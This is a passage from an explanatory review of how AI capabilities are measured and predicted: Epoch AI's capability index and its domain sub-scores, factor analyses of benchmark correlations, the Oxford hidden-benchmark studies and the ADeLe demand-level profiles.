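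Correlations between separate benchmarks avoid this problem. Epoch AI sorted benchmarks by hand into mathematics, coding, reasoning and other, and found a median correlation of 0.79 within categories and 0.68 between them. One passage in its account of the analysis reverses the two figures, almost certainly by mistake, because the summary on the same page and Epoch AI's newsletter both give 0.79 within categories.

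The small sample is the more serious limitation. Some pairs of benchmarks had as few as five models in common, and with five models, two unrelated benchmarks would have a rank correlation of 0.7 or more about 12% of the time. Like the spread of release dates, this is a reason not to read much into the small gap between the two medians.

Ho and colleagues also measured how closely the formula reproduces the benchmark scores. On average, it explained 71% of the variance for benchmarks with more than 25 results and 81% for those with more than 40. They had fitted the formula to these same scores, so the figures don't measure how well it predicts scores left out of the fit.

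The unexplained part can be large for an individual model. In Epoch AI's data, three models with an ECI of 138.6 got very different scores on OTIS Mock AIME. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 73%, OpenAI's o3-mini 64% and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 40%. The test conditions probably explain some of this spread. Claude Opus 4.1 scored 69% in another run, with a budget for reasoning before it answered, and its ECI rose to 140.6. Still, an ECI of 138.6 alone would have been a poor guide to a model's score on this test.

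The index predicted AI models' time horizons better than most individual benchmarks did in a test by Ho and colleagues. A time horizon, as defined by the research organisation METR, is the length of task a model can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes skilled people. The researchers fitted a line relating index scores to the logarithm of the time horizon for about 60% of the models, and the line accounted for 85% of the variance in the rest. Only 18 individual benchmarks had enough data for the same test, and they accounted for a median of 62%. Six of the 18 beat the index, but each of those six had data on at most 13 models, about half as many as the index.

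SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of programming problems, predicted time horizons worse than guessing the average would have. This is surprising because METR's tasks are mostly software tasks. The result supports the composite, at least over a single benchmark. A sub-score built from several software benchmarks might have done better.

This is an easy kind of held-out prediction because the models came from several years, during which both capability and time horizons rose, and a random split puts old and new models in both the fitting and test sets. Predicting future progress is harder. Ho and colleagues found that a forecast made from data available in September 2024 would have slightly underestimated the following year's progress. They attribute this to the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer.

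### The second component

Principal component analysis is another way to check whether one number is enough. Epoch AI used benchmarks created since 2023 and models with at least eight scores, and estimated each missing score from the five most similar results. The benchmarks with the largest weights on the first component all have positive weights, from 0.30 for GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, to 0.19 for the hardest tier of FrontierMath. A model must therefore be good at many things to score well on this component. The component explains about half the variance, but this may be an overestimate, because filling gaps from similar results can make the data look more orderly than they are.

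Epoch AI tested which of the other components were real by running the same analysis on random data of the same shape. Any component no larger than its random counterpart could be noise. The second component was borderline, and the rest looked like noise.

The second component, which Epoch AI named "Claudiness", gives its largest positive weights to The Agent Company and OSUniverse, two tests in which a model carries out office or computer tasks. It gives negative weights to tests of video understanding and physical reasoning from images, and to the hardest tier of FrontierMath. The five models that scored highest on this component were all versions of Claude, and GPT-5 was among the five lowest.

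Ho and colleagues found a similar pattern in the errors of their formula. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better on SWE-bench Verified than the formula predicted, while Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, which uses images, several Claude models scored below the formula's predictions and Gemini models scored above them. The researchers call this weak evidence of specialisation, but it is still useful because two different methods point to the same companies and roughly the same skills.

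### Why the scores cannot show what causes them

A large first component is compatible with both the "deep" world, where one ability underlies all the scores, and the "contingent" world, where developers work on each ability separately. Suppose a developer's new model scores 10 points higher than its predecessor in both mathematics and programming. In the deep world, the developer made one improvement that raised both scores, while in the contingent world it paid for thousands of mathematics problems and thousands of programming exercises. Both histories produce the same scores and, if every developer does the same, the same correlations and first component. Only an experiment could distinguish the two worlds, such as training a model on mathematics alone and checking whether its programming improves.

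The history of AI has examples of both. AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go program, played better than any human but could do nothing else. Early language models learned to predict the next word of ordinary web text and then outperformed specialised programs on many language tasks. Epoch AI takes Claude's profile as slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic's concentration on programming did not make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics. It considers the amounts developers spend on specialised training data to be stronger evidence. But this spending is also compatible with a deep world if training in one field helps in others.

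Epoch AI suggests testing models on something unusual that was not in their training data, to find out whether the general component still predicts their scores. This is hard for outsiders, who do not know what the training data contained. Published benchmarks may also be a biased sample, since tests on which the best models fail tend to attract attention.

The answer also affects whether a company can keep hacking skill out of its models. In the contingent world, it could stop training them in hacking and keep most of their other skills. In the deep world, hacking skill would come with general progress even if the company didn't want it, so the composite score would be a good warning of it.

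### Separate indices for mathematics and software

Epoch AI also publishes sub-scores for individual domains on the same scale as the general index. As *Domain-specific ECI* explains, Epoch AI keeps each benchmark's difficulty and slope from the general index, then re-estimates each model's capability using only its results in one domain. If a model has a Math-ECI of 160 and a general ECI of 155, it performs as well in mathematics as Epoch AI would expect from a model with a general ECI of 160.

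The gap between a model's Math-ECI and its general ECI understates how specialised the model is, because the mathematics benchmarks also count towards the general index. Suppose half of a model's results are in mathematics and imply a score of 160, while the other half imply 150. With equal weights, its general ECI would be 155, so its Math-ECI would be only 5 points above its general ECI but 10 points above its level on the other benchmarks.

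A model can receive one of these sub-scores with results from only two benchmarks in a domain. Epoch AI estimates the uncertainty partly by repeatedly sampling the model's own results with replacement. With two results, A and B, each sample can only contain A twice, B twice, or one of each. The resulting interval cannot reflect how the model would have done on a third benchmark of a different kind.

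Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (May 2026) is the clearest use of these indices so far. It found that Claude models exceeded their general ECI on software benchmarks in most generations, including recent ones, and fell below it on mathematics benchmarks. The mathematics gap may be closing, since the Math-ECI for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 was within 1 point of the general ECI, a difference smaller than the usual margin of error. These scores are relative to other language models, so a high software score does not mean that software tasks are easier for the model than for a person.

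By September 2026, the general ECI and the software sub-score ranked two leading models in opposite orders. Epoch AI gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra a general ECI of 166 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 a general ECI of 164, but in software Astra scored 164 and Fable 5.1 scored 167. Astra also set a record of 170 in mathematics. A buyer looking for a programming assistant would choose a different model depending on which score they used, though measurement error could account for either the 2-point or the 3-point difference.

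The domain indices cannot show whether models have improved faster in mathematics or in software, because Epoch AI rescales each index so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. If software ability had grown twice as much as mathematical ability between those two models, both indices would still rise by 20 points. The indices can reveal a sudden jump in one domain, or a family of models whose domain score moves from below its general score to above it. But a safety team that wanted to know whether one dangerous skill was growing faster than the rest would need a measure that isn't scaled to show the same growth in every domain.

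Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, the two anchors, each have the same score in every domain by definition, so other models appear strong or weak in a domain only in comparison with them. Yet the anchors were at opposite ends of the second component, which makes them two of the most specialised models in that analysis.

Neither index covers hacking. The general index includes almost no cyber benchmarks, so Epoch AI had to add 34 to build a separate Cyber ECI.

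### Four skills instead of one

In a 2026 forum post, researchers extended the ECI to four skills so that they could put people and AI models on the same scales. A single number could not do this. Most people solve nearly all the puzzles in ARC-AGI but do little better than chance on difficult science questions, while many models show the opposite pattern, so any single ranking of the two groups is wrong on one of those tests.

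In the extended model, each test-taker has four abilities, and each benchmark has a weight for how much it depends on each ability. The researchers multiply each ability by its weight, add the results, subtract the benchmark's difficulty and put the total through the same S-shaped curve as before. Because the results are added, a strong ability can make up for a weak one. The researchers also tried a version in which a benchmark requires all its abilities at once, but could not get the calculation to converge.

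The researchers did not set the weights in advance, so they named each skill after the benchmarks that depended on it most. They labeled the four skills fluid intelligence (abstract puzzles), scientific knowledge and reasoning, agentic capabilities (long tasks that a model carries out step by step), and legacy question answering (older question-and-answer tests).

The version with four skills predicted scores better than the version with one. The researchers estimated the probability that each version would give to each correct score if that score were left out of the data, then added up the logarithms of these probabilities. The four-skill version's total was about 1,000 points higher than the one-skill version's, with a standard error of 33, and 191 points higher than that of a version with three skills.

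Some of this improvement probably comes from including people, because a single scale fits their results worst. But only about 50 of the results were from humans, so they are unlikely to account for all of it. Leaving out one score at a time is also a fairly easy test, because the model's other results remain available. It gives little evidence of how well the four skills would predict results for a new model, or on a benchmark unlike any in the collection.

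The extra skills also made the results less stable. Only 6% of the possible scores were available, and at first repeated runs found two different sets of skills that explained them. The researchers got a single set by assuming that experts do at least as well as less qualified people on every skill, and that each new model in a family tends to be better than the last. Even then, four of the ten runs disagreed with the others about the agentic capabilities of people and 18 older or smaller models. For legacy question answering, recent models' scores come mostly from the assumption that newer models tend to be better, because nobody had tested those models on the benchmarks that define the skill.

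None of the four skills corresponds to a particular danger. Scientific knowledge and reasoning, for example, combines two benchmarks of knowledge relevant to biological and chemical weapons with ordinary science questions and FrontierMath. A high score for that skill could therefore reflect dangerous knowledge, harmless scientific ability or both.

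## Predicting a benchmark from the others: the Oxford studies

The study of the four-skill ECI left out one score at a time. A harder test is to hide a whole benchmark and build the predictor from the rest of the suite. Two researchers at the Oxford Internet Institute published tests of this kind in 2026. In February, Kearns compared ways of estimating a model's abilities by how well they predicted hidden benchmarks. In August, Zhu asked whether several scores predict a hidden benchmark better than one overall score.

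Both researchers predicted benchmark results, not harms, and neither included a hacking benchmark. Their results show how much information about a model is lost when its scores are combined into one number, but not whether that information matters for risk.

### The general factor in early language models

The Oxford studies build on work from 2023 and 2024, when public leaderboards had grown large enough for researchers to analyse models' test scores the way psychologists analyse people's. Ilić and Gignac (2023), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, examined 591 models and 12 tests. Every pair of tests correlated positively, and the average correlation was 0.73, compared with 0.45 to 0.50 for tests of human abilities. A general factor accounted for about 66% of the variance, compared with 40 to 50% in people.

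They had also expected to find four narrower factors, for reasoning, mathematical knowledge, reading and subject knowledge. The data did not fit that structure, and only the general factor and a combined factor for reading and subject knowledge remained.

The comparison with people probably exaggerates how general the models' ability was. Half of the AI tests had 300 questions or more, which reduces the effect of luck and raises correlations. The tests were also less varied than a good human test battery. None covered spatial ability, and nine of the twelve came from MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions. Even so, the lowest correlation in the data, 0.35, was between two short sets of questions from the same elementary mathematics test.

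Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023), in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, reached a different answer with 29 models and 27 tasks. They found three factors that together accounted for 82% of the variance, and interpreted them as comprehension, reasoning and language modelling (predicting the next piece of a text). Models trained to follow instructions tended to do better at reasoning and worse at language modelling, a trade-off that an overall score would hide. But 29 models are very few for so many tasks, and the three factors fit the data poorly, scoring 0.70 on an index where 1 is a perfect fit and 0.90 is the usual minimum.

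The number of factors found also depends on the rule for when to stop looking for more. Zhu points out that Maimon and colleagues found eight factors among 60 models, using a more permissive rule than many researchers use.

### From a few dimensions to new tasks

*Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) used a summary of known results, similar to a factor, to predict new ones.

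An ordinary scaling law describes how performance improves as a developer trains the same kind of model with more computing power. Fitting one is expensive, and most developers release only three to five sizes of a model. Ruan and colleagues instead used 77 published models from 21 families, where a family is a set of models of different sizes built in the same way. They assumed two relationships:

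ability = family's starting level + family's efficiency × log(training compute)

performance on a new task = S-shaped curve of (weighted abilities + constant)

The relationship between computing power and ability differs between model families because some developers get more ability from the same computing power, but the relationship between ability and performance is the same for every model. If two models have the same abilities, they should do equally well on the new task, even if one needed ten times as much computing power to train. Models from all families can therefore help show how ability turns into performance.

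The researchers measured the abilities by applying principal component analysis to scores on standard benchmarks. The first component accounted for nearly 80% of the variance, and the first three together accounted for about 97%. The first was a weighted average of all the benchmarks, the second emphasised mathematics and coding, and the third mainly reflected programming.

They then used only models weaker than GPT-3.5 to predict how well GPT-4 would do on agentic tasks. The prediction was accurate. Programming ability contributed most to it, which an average of all the benchmarks would not have shown.

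### Separating size from ability

Kearns argues that researchers mistake size for ability in both the factor studies and observational scaling laws. Large models do better than small ones at almost everything, so any method of extracting shared variation will pick up size first. He tested this on 4,395 open models, using 19 short tests from the BIG-Bench Hard collection, such as detecting sarcasm and keeping track of objects as they change places.

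A plain factor model produced one factor that accounted for 72% of the variance the tests share. Parameter count alone accounted for 47% of the differences between models on that factor. When Kearns removed the part of each test's scores that parameter count could predict, the average correlation between tests fell from 0.64 to 0.48, so parameter count explains some of the overlap between tests but leaves much of it unexplained.

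In his alternative, the structured capabilities model, model size is one influence on several abilities, and each test score depends on those abilities plus an error specific to the test. Principal component analysis has no such error term, so quirks in one test's wording or format can distort its estimates of ability. The structured model also relates abilities to scores with an S-shaped curve instead of the plain model's straight line.

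In the structured model, the three largest factors accounted for 41%, 36% and 14% of the common variance, so no single factor dominated. Kearns also tested a version with the S-shaped curve but without size, and the split was almost identical, at 41%, 37% and 14%. This suggests that the curve broke up the dominant factor, rather than the information about size. Kearns instead takes the structured model's result as evidence that the dominant factor was only a proxy for size.

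Adding size improved fit on two measures that balance a model's accuracy against its complexity, but the versions without size did slightly better on measures of accuracy alone.

To test prediction, Kearns hid each of the 19 benchmarks in turn and estimated the models' abilities from the other 18. He then fitted a line relating those abilities to scores on the hidden benchmark, using the 80% of models that scored lowest on it, and predicted the scores of the top 20%. This setup is relevant to safety because a developer often has to judge a model stronger than any it has seen before.

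The table gives average squared errors on the transformed scale that Kearns used for scores. The last column leaves out Temporal sequences, a reasoning test on which every method did very badly.

| Predictor | All 19 tests | Without Temporal sequences |
|---|---|---|
| Structured capabilities | 1.16 | 0.89 |
| Principal components | 1.47 | 0.99 |
| Model size alone | 3.56 | 2.35 |

Both ways of estimating abilities gave better predictions than model size on every test. A model's results on other tests are therefore much more informative than its number of parameters.

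The advantage of structured capabilities over principal components is much less certain. The structured model had the smaller error on 12 of the 19 tests, but one test, Temporal sequences, accounted for about 70% of the average gain. Kearns reports that the difference is not statistically significant (p = 0.64), but his calculation treats the two sets of errors as independent. Comparing the methods test by test is more sensitive, and the difference is still not significant (p of about 0.18).

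Kearns did not compare either method with a simple average of the other tests, so his results cannot show whether several ability scores predict better than one.

### Do economic benchmarks form a factor of their own?

Zhu did make that comparison, using a leaderboard run by Artificial Analysis, a company that tests every model the same way. The data came from a July 6, 2026 snapshot covering 421 model configurations and 12 benchmarks. A configuration is a model at one setting, such as a low or high limit on how long it reasons, so the same model can appear more than once.

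Four of the benchmarks are "economic", meaning they imitate paid work. GDPval covers professional tasks, Terminal-Bench v2.1 covers work at the command line, and two others test whether a model can serve customers while using software tools. The other eight cover areas such as science, physics, coding and reading long documents. Only 96 configurations had results on all twelve benchmarks, and Zhu based the main tests on those.

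Zhu wrote down four hypotheses, with a pass mark for each, before collecting the data. A file record shows that the plan was saved 59 minutes before the data snapshot, though Zhu acknowledges that this is weaker evidence than an entry in a public registry.

Zhu began by using parallel analysis to decide how many factors the data support. This method compares the data with random data, as Epoch AI did for its components.

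Each standardised benchmark has a variance of 1, so the total variance of the 12 benchmarks is 12. If the benchmarks were unrelated and the sample were enormous, every component would have a variance of 1. With only 96 configurations, some components of random data will have larger variances by chance. The first component's variance exceeds 1.79 in only 5% of random datasets, and the second's exceeds 1.57 in only 5%. In the real data, the first component had a variance of 9.53, far above its threshold, but the second had only 0.91. Zhu therefore kept one factor. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* reports the same result with data from the same leaderboard.

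This test is hard for a second factor to pass when the first is so strong. The first component left only 2.47 of the total variance of 12 for the other eleven components, and the second would have needed 1.57 of that, or 64%, to pass. Testing more models would have helped only a little, because the threshold cannot fall below 1.

Zhu also reports that the first factor accounts for 74.5% of the common variance in a three-factor analysis. With only one factor, the share would be 100% by definition. The share also depends on the method. It rose to 90.2% when Zhu kept one configuration of each model, and to 94.5% when Zhu used the models' ranks instead of their scores.

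Zhu then adjusted for release date, which accounts for about half of the variation in the first factor. For each benchmark, Zhu fitted a straight line relating scores to release date and kept only each score's difference from the line. If the line gives 50 for models released in March and one of them scores 58, its adjusted score is 8. Repeating the factor analysis on the adjusted scores shows what the benchmarks still have in common among models of the same age.

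The first factor's share fell from 74.5% to 59.6%, a drop of 14.9 percentage points. Zhu had set the threshold at a 15-point drop and reports the hypothesis as not met. The narrow miss matters less than the uncertainty, because the 95% interval runs from a rise of 5.3 points to a drop of 32.7. Adjusting for date also removes some real progress, since newer models have better data and training methods.

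Parallel analysis of the adjusted scores again supported only one factor, so by the rule set in advance, the economic benchmarks do not form a factor of their own. When Zhu extracted three factors anyway, all four economic benchmarks depended mainly on the same one. That factor was not purely economic, however. A general-knowledge test that penalizes false answers also depended on it strongly, as did a harder version of Terminal-Bench, which Zhu had classed as scientific coding.

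### Predicting a hidden benchmark

The predictive test used the same 96 configurations. Zhu hid one economic benchmark and divided the configurations into five groups, or folds. For each fold, the procedure was:

1. Set the fold aside.
2. Estimate three factors from the other eleven benchmarks, using only the configurations in the remaining four folds.
3. Fit an equation that predicts the hidden benchmark from those factors, again using only the four folds.
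4. Apply the factors and the equation to the fold set aside, and record the errors.

Zhu repeated this for all five folds and all four economic benchmarks. Re-estimating the factors each time matters because factors computed from all 96 configurations would contain information about the ones being predicted.

The procedure uses the hidden benchmark's scores for about 77 configurations to help fit the equation, which then predicts the scores of the other 19. The test therefore resembles running an expensive benchmark on most models and estimating the results for a few more.

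Zhu did the same with other predictors, including the mean index, which is the average of the other eleven benchmarks. An R-squared of 1 means perfect prediction, and 0 means predicting no better than always guessing the hidden benchmark's average score. Errors are in standard deviations of the hidden benchmark.

| Predictor | Typical error | R-squared |
|---|---|---|
| First factor alone | 0.950 | 0.110 |
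| Release timing and model scale | 0.741 | 0.459 |
| Mean index | 0.474 | 0.771 |
| Three factors | 0.433 | 0.808 |
| Three factors and details of the model | 0.438 | 0.800 |

The mean index is a strong predictor, and the three factors are somewhat better. They reduce the average squared error by 0.037 (95% interval 0.019 to 0.055), about a sixth of the error the mean index leaves. If models' scores on the hidden benchmark had a standard deviation of 15 points, the typical error would fall from 7.1 points to 6.5. The improvement was clear for three of the four economic benchmarks. For the fourth, a customer-service test called τ²-Bench, the interval included zero.

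The three factors also reduced the squared error on the eight non-economic benchmarks, by an average of 0.048. The suite therefore contains information that is lost in its average, but this information helps predict academic tests as well as economic ones.

The result also doesn't show that academic tests alone could predict economic ones, because when Zhu hid one economic benchmark, the other three remained among the predictors. When Zhu hid Terminal-Bench v2.1, the hard version of Terminal-Bench also remained. Zhu acknowledges that hiding the whole group at once would be a better test.

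Zhu adjusted for release date in the factor analysis but not in this test, so part of the mean index's predictive power comes from later models scoring higher. Release timing and model scale alone gave an R-squared of 0.459.

### Why the first factor predicts so badly

The first factor accounts for 74.5% of the common variance but has an R-squared of only 0.110, probably because the two figures describe different versions of the factor.

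Zhu extracted three factors and then rotated them, a standard step that redefines the factors so that each lines up with a smaller group of benchmarks. The 74.5% figure describes the first factor before rotation, when it resembles an average of all the benchmarks. The predictions use the rotated factors, and Zhu's formula for scoring models on them removes much of what the factors have in common.

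A simplified case with two abilities shows how much difference this makes. Suppose the two abilities correlate at 0.7 and overall ability is their sum. The formula then gives each model a first score proportional to

first ability − 0.7 × second ability

Being strong at both abilities raises a model's score very little. Across all models, this score accounts for only 15% of the variance in overall ability, and the second score alone accounts for no more. But the two scores together determine overall ability exactly, because adding them recovers what the formula removed. Similarly, Zhu's first factor can predict well alongside the other two even if it predicts badly alone.

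The mean index is also a general score, and its R-squared is 0.771, so the 0.110 is not evidence that general scores predict badly. Shmueli's warning would still apply to the unrotated factor, which explains a large share of the variance but may not predict well.

One passage in Zhu's paper gives the first factor as the baseline for the main comparison, but the results table and the description of the procedure use the mean index. The table is right, because the three factors reduced the squared error by 0.037, and the reduction would have been about 0.7 if the baseline were the first factor.

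### How much depends on the method

The gain from three factors also depends on the kind of equation. Zhu's main results use ridge regression, which predicts a score from a weighted sum and keeps the weights small to avoid fitting chance patterns. A similar linear method gave almost the same gain, 0.036.

Zhu also tried two methods based on decision trees, which sort models into groups using a series of tests, such as whether the first factor is above a certain value. With both methods, the three factors predicted all four economic benchmarks worse than the mean index did. They increased the squared error by 0.18 with one method and by 0.23 with the other, roughly doubling it.

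This result probably reflects how decision trees work more than it reflects the benchmarks. Overall ability is spread across the three factor scores, and a linear equation can recover it by adding them. A tree splits on one score at a time, so it needs many splits to approximate a sum, and 77 configurations are too few to support them. The mean index doesn't require these extra splits because it is already an average.

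Ridge regression had the lowest errors with both the mean index and the three factors, so it is a reasonable choice. But Zhu's plan did not specify a method, and the choice of method changed the result by much more than 0.037. An analyst with a small sample and no good reason to assume a linear relationship may do better with the mean index.

The number of factors matters less. With ridge regression, the gain was 0.021 for two factors, 0.037 for three, 0.058 for four and 0.059 for five. Parallel analysis supported only one factor, yet each additional factor up to the fourth noticeably improved predictions. Zhu's explanation is that a dimension has to account for a lot of variance to count as a factor in parallel analysis, but even a small one can improve a forecast.

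### A two-test protocol for new benchmarks

Zhu recommends that anyone who builds a new benchmark run both tests on it. The structural test adjusts every benchmark for release date and checks whether the new one separates from the general factor. The predictive test hides the new benchmark and checks whether several factors from the existing suite predict it better than the mean index does.

In Zhu's interpretation, a benchmark that passes both tests adds a distinct ability to the suite. If it passes only the predictive test, it shares something with the existing benchmarks that their average does not capture. If it passes neither, it mostly measures general progress again.

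This last interpretation can mislead when a benchmark is unlike anything in the suite. Suppose someone adds a hacking benchmark to a suite of mathematics, science and reading benchmarks. If hacking skill has little to do with those subjects, several factors built from the existing scores will predict the hacking score no better than the average of those scores does. The hacking benchmark would fail the predictive test because it is so different, which is also the reason to include it. Zhu recognises the problem and says such a benchmark needs an external criterion.

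Predictability also means something different to a benchmark's builder than to someone assessing risk. A safety team could often save money by skipping a hacking test that the mean index predicts almost perfectly, but it has to run the test if the index predicts it badly.

### Commonsense benchmarks and related tasks

Gevers and Daelemans (2026), in *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, came a little closer to predicting outside outcomes by testing whether commonsense benchmarks predict performance on tasks that should require common sense. They tested 23 open models from six families on four well-known commonsense benchmarks, revised versions of those four, and eight other tasks. The other tasks included recognising sarcasm, understanding indirect requests, working out what someone with a mistaken belief would expect, and judging whether a story is physically plausible.

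Some correlations were strong, such as the 0.88 between WinoGrande, a benchmark that tests whether a model can resolve ambiguous references, and the task about mistaken beliefs. But a generally better model might do well on both without being especially good at common sense, so the researchers adjusted for model size, family and scores on three benchmarks of other subjects, such as grammar and science. After they also corrected for the number of comparisons, no correlation was statistically significant. They call this "insufficient evidence" that commonsense scores add anything beyond broader capability. With only 23 models and so many adjustments, they could easily have missed a real effect.

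A second analysis was more favourable to the commonsense scores. Gevers and Daelemans fitted an equation to five model families, used it to predict the scores of the models in the sixth, and repeated this for each family. For the task about mistaken beliefs, adding commonsense scores to size and the other benchmarks raised R-squared from −0.28, which is worse than guessing the average, to 0.48. For the task about physical plausibility, R-squared rose from 0.04 to 0.45. Commonsense scores did not produce useful predictions for sarcasm, and for several other tasks the result depended on how the researchers measured accuracy. Because there were only six families, they treat all these figures as descriptive.

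Across all the pairs, benchmarks correlated less strongly with tasks in their own domain than with tasks in other domains, although one would expect a benchmark of social reasoning, for example, to predict social tasks best. As with narrow abilities in employment tests, a tester cannot assume that a sub-score predicts an outcome just because the two have similar names.

Improving the benchmarks did not make them better predictors either. Three of the four revised versions ranked models much as the originals had. The fourth, a paraphrase of WinoGrande, ranked them differently, but its correlation with the task about mistaken beliefs was only 0.35. Removing flawed or ambiguous questions can make a benchmark fairer without making it better at predicting anything else.

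All eight tasks were tests with fixed answers, and the smallest had only 31 questions. The researchers scored each model by the probabilities it gave to the possible answers, so no model had to write a reply, use a tool or interact with a person.

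## ADeLe: predicting single tasks from a profile of abilities

The Oxford studies predicted models' scores on whole benchmarks. People who use a model usually have one task in mind, and they cannot tell from an average of 80% on a mathematics benchmark which problems the model will get wrong. ADeLe (AI Evaluation with Demand Levels) predicts success on single tasks. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues introduced it in a 2025 preprint, *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, and *Nature* published the study in April 2026.

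The researchers argue that average scores do not explain why a model fails or predict how it will do on new tasks. An average depends on the mix of questions as well as on the model, so adding harder questions lowers it even if the model has not changed.

### Rating tasks and models on the same scales

Zhou and colleagues wrote instructions for rating how demanding any text-based task is on 18 scales. Eleven scales cover mental abilities, such as logical reasoning, attention and understanding other minds. Five cover fields of knowledge, and the last two cover how unusual the task is and how long it would take a competent person.

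GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, applies the instructions and gives each task a level for each ability, from 0 (no demand) to 5 or more. Suppose the task is to predict where a girl will look for her marble after someone moves it while she is out of the room. This might rate 4 for understanding other minds and 0 for quantitative reasoning. As a rule of thumb, each extra level means about a tenth as many people could meet the demand.

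To profile a model, the researchers run it on 16,108 questions that GPT-4o has rated. For each scale, they plot the share of questions the model gets right at each level and fit an S-shaped curve. Each level includes only questions on which no other demand is higher, so a question that needs level-3 knowledge but level-5 reasoning does not count against the model's knowledge. The model's ability is roughly the level at which it succeeds half the time.

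Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, for example, has an ability of 4.3 in natural science. It correctly answered 62% of the questions used to estimate this ability. If a tester repeated each of the 699 hardest questions 500 times, the model's average score would fall below 40%, but its ability would still be 4.3 because its success rate at each level would not change. An ordinary science sub-score would fall with the average. The ability estimate also does not depend on how other models performed, unlike the ECI.

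A tester can then compare a new task's demands with the model's abilities. In their main experiments, Zhou and colleagues instead trained a random forest, which is a large collection of decision trees, to estimate the probability that a model will answer a question correctly. They trained a separate forest on each model's past results, using the 18 demand ratings of each question and a nineteenth number for how hard the answer is to guess. The forest does not use the 18 ability estimates, so its accuracy is direct evidence for the demand ratings but only indirect evidence for the ability profile.

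### Two models with the same average

A profile can distinguish between models with the same overall test score, as an invented example shows. Half the questions in a test need level-4 knowledge of natural science and level-1 quantitative reasoning, and the other half need the reverse. Model A has an ability of 5 in science and 3 in quantitative reasoning, while model B has 3 and 5. The probability of meeting a single demand follows the ECI's formula, with the demand in place of the benchmark's difficulty and a slope of 1.5. A model's chance of success on a question is the lower of its two probabilities. Model A meets a level-4 science demand with a probability of 0.82 and a level-4 quantitative demand with a probability of 0.18, so it scores 50% on the test. Model B's probabilities are reversed, so it also scores 50%.

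A user asks why a medicine loses strength in sunlight, which needs level-4 science and level-1 quantitative reasoning. A second user asks the same question and also how much will be left after two years on a sunny shelf, which raises the quantitative demand to level 4.

| Task | Model A | Model B | Prediction from the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explain why the medicine weakens | 82% | 18% | 50% |
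| Explain it and calculate how much is left | 18% | 18% | 50% |

For the first task, the profiles distinguish two models with the same average. For the second, the average overestimates how well both models would do, because each lacks one of the abilities the task needs. An average could similarly overstate the danger from a model if a harmful project needed several skills at once. But a user who can do the calculation needs only the explanation, which model A would probably provide.

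### Familiar and unfamiliar tasks

Zhou and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Meta and DeepSeek on questions from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks. The tasks included law school admission tests, olympiad mathematics, chemistry and medical calculations. The weakest model, Babbage-002, answered 10% of the questions correctly, and the strongest, o1, answered 84%.

The researchers compared the demand ratings with two other ways of predicting whether the tested model would answer a question correctly. One used the average of the question's word embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meanings of words. The other used a small language model, Llama 3.1 8B, which they fine-tuned (trained further) to make the prediction from the question's text.

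The study scored each method's predictions on two measures. Ranking accuracy is the probability that a method predicts a higher chance of success for a question the model gets right than for one it gets wrong, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Calibration error is the average gap between predicted and actual success rates. If a method predicts 70% success on a group of questions and the model gets 60% of them right, the gap is 0.10.

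In the easiest test, the predictors had trained on other questions from the same tasks. The researchers then withheld whole tasks from the training data, and finally whole benchmarks. The averages in the table give more weight to more accurate models.

| Hidden questions | Measure | Demand ratings | Embeddings | Fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From familiar tasks | Ranking accuracy | 0.839 | 0.805 | 0.840 |
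| From familiar tasks | Calibration error | 0.011 | 0.032 | 0.043 |
| From new tasks | Ranking accuracy | 0.810 | 0.740 | 0.788 |
| From new tasks | Calibration error | 0.022 | 0.047 | 0.075 |
| From new benchmarks | Ranking accuracy | 0.747 | 0.480 | 0.692 |
| From new benchmarks | Calibration error | 0.037 | 0.114 | 0.121 |

The simplest baseline, the model's average score, gives every question the same probability of being answered correctly. Its ranking accuracy is therefore 0.5, and it is well calibrated only for questions similar to those used to compute the average.

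On familiar tasks, the demand ratings rank questions no better than the fine-tuned model does, but they are better calibrated and need much less computation. Once GPT-4o has rated the questions, training the random forest takes about 4 seconds on a laptop processor, compared with 300 hours on a graphics processor for the fine-tuned model. The ratings' advantage in ranking is largest on new benchmarks, where the embeddings do slightly worse than guessing. For GPT-4o, the ratings scored 0.83 on these benchmarks, the fine-tuned model 0.74 and the embeddings 0.40.

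For o1, the most accurate model, the ratings' advantage in ranking on new benchmarks almost disappeared (0.710 against 0.704 for the fine-tuned model), but the ratings were still much better calibrated, with an error of 0.015 against 0.095. Zhou and colleagues attribute the weaker ranking partly to a shortage of very hard questions, since the best models often succeeded even at level 5. The shortage also affects the ability estimates. Some are above 5, where the researchers had no separate levels to test, and the fitted curves rely heavily on an assumption that success falls to zero by level 20. A safety team would need harder questions before using the method on the far stronger models released since o1.

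### Does the profile matter, or only the difficulty?

These comparisons do not isolate the benefit of having 18 scales. A question that is hard on one scale is often hard on several, so the random forest may be predicting mostly from overall difficulty. The average-score baseline does not account for difficulty, so a method that does can beat it without using any information about a model's particular strengths.

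A stricter test would give each question a single difficulty rating and measure how much the separate scales improve on that rating's predictions. In a 2026 essay, the researchers, writing as the ADeLe Team, claim that several dimensions predict substantially better than a single one, such as the time a task takes. But the preprint reports that six dimensions predict about as well as the full set, so many of the scales add little to the forecast, even if they help explain a failure.

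The ratings also help check what a sub-score measures. One benchmark in the collection, a civil service exam, is supposed to test logical reasoning, but Zhou and colleagues found that its questions also place considerable demands on several other abilities, so a low score could reflect a weakness in any of them. The ADeLe Team compared the abilities that the designers of 14 benchmarks claimed to measure with those the ratings identified. The overlap never exceeded 40%, and nine benchmarks had none. The standard is demanding, since a benchmark that tests the right ability can still fail if its questions cover too narrow a range of difficulty.

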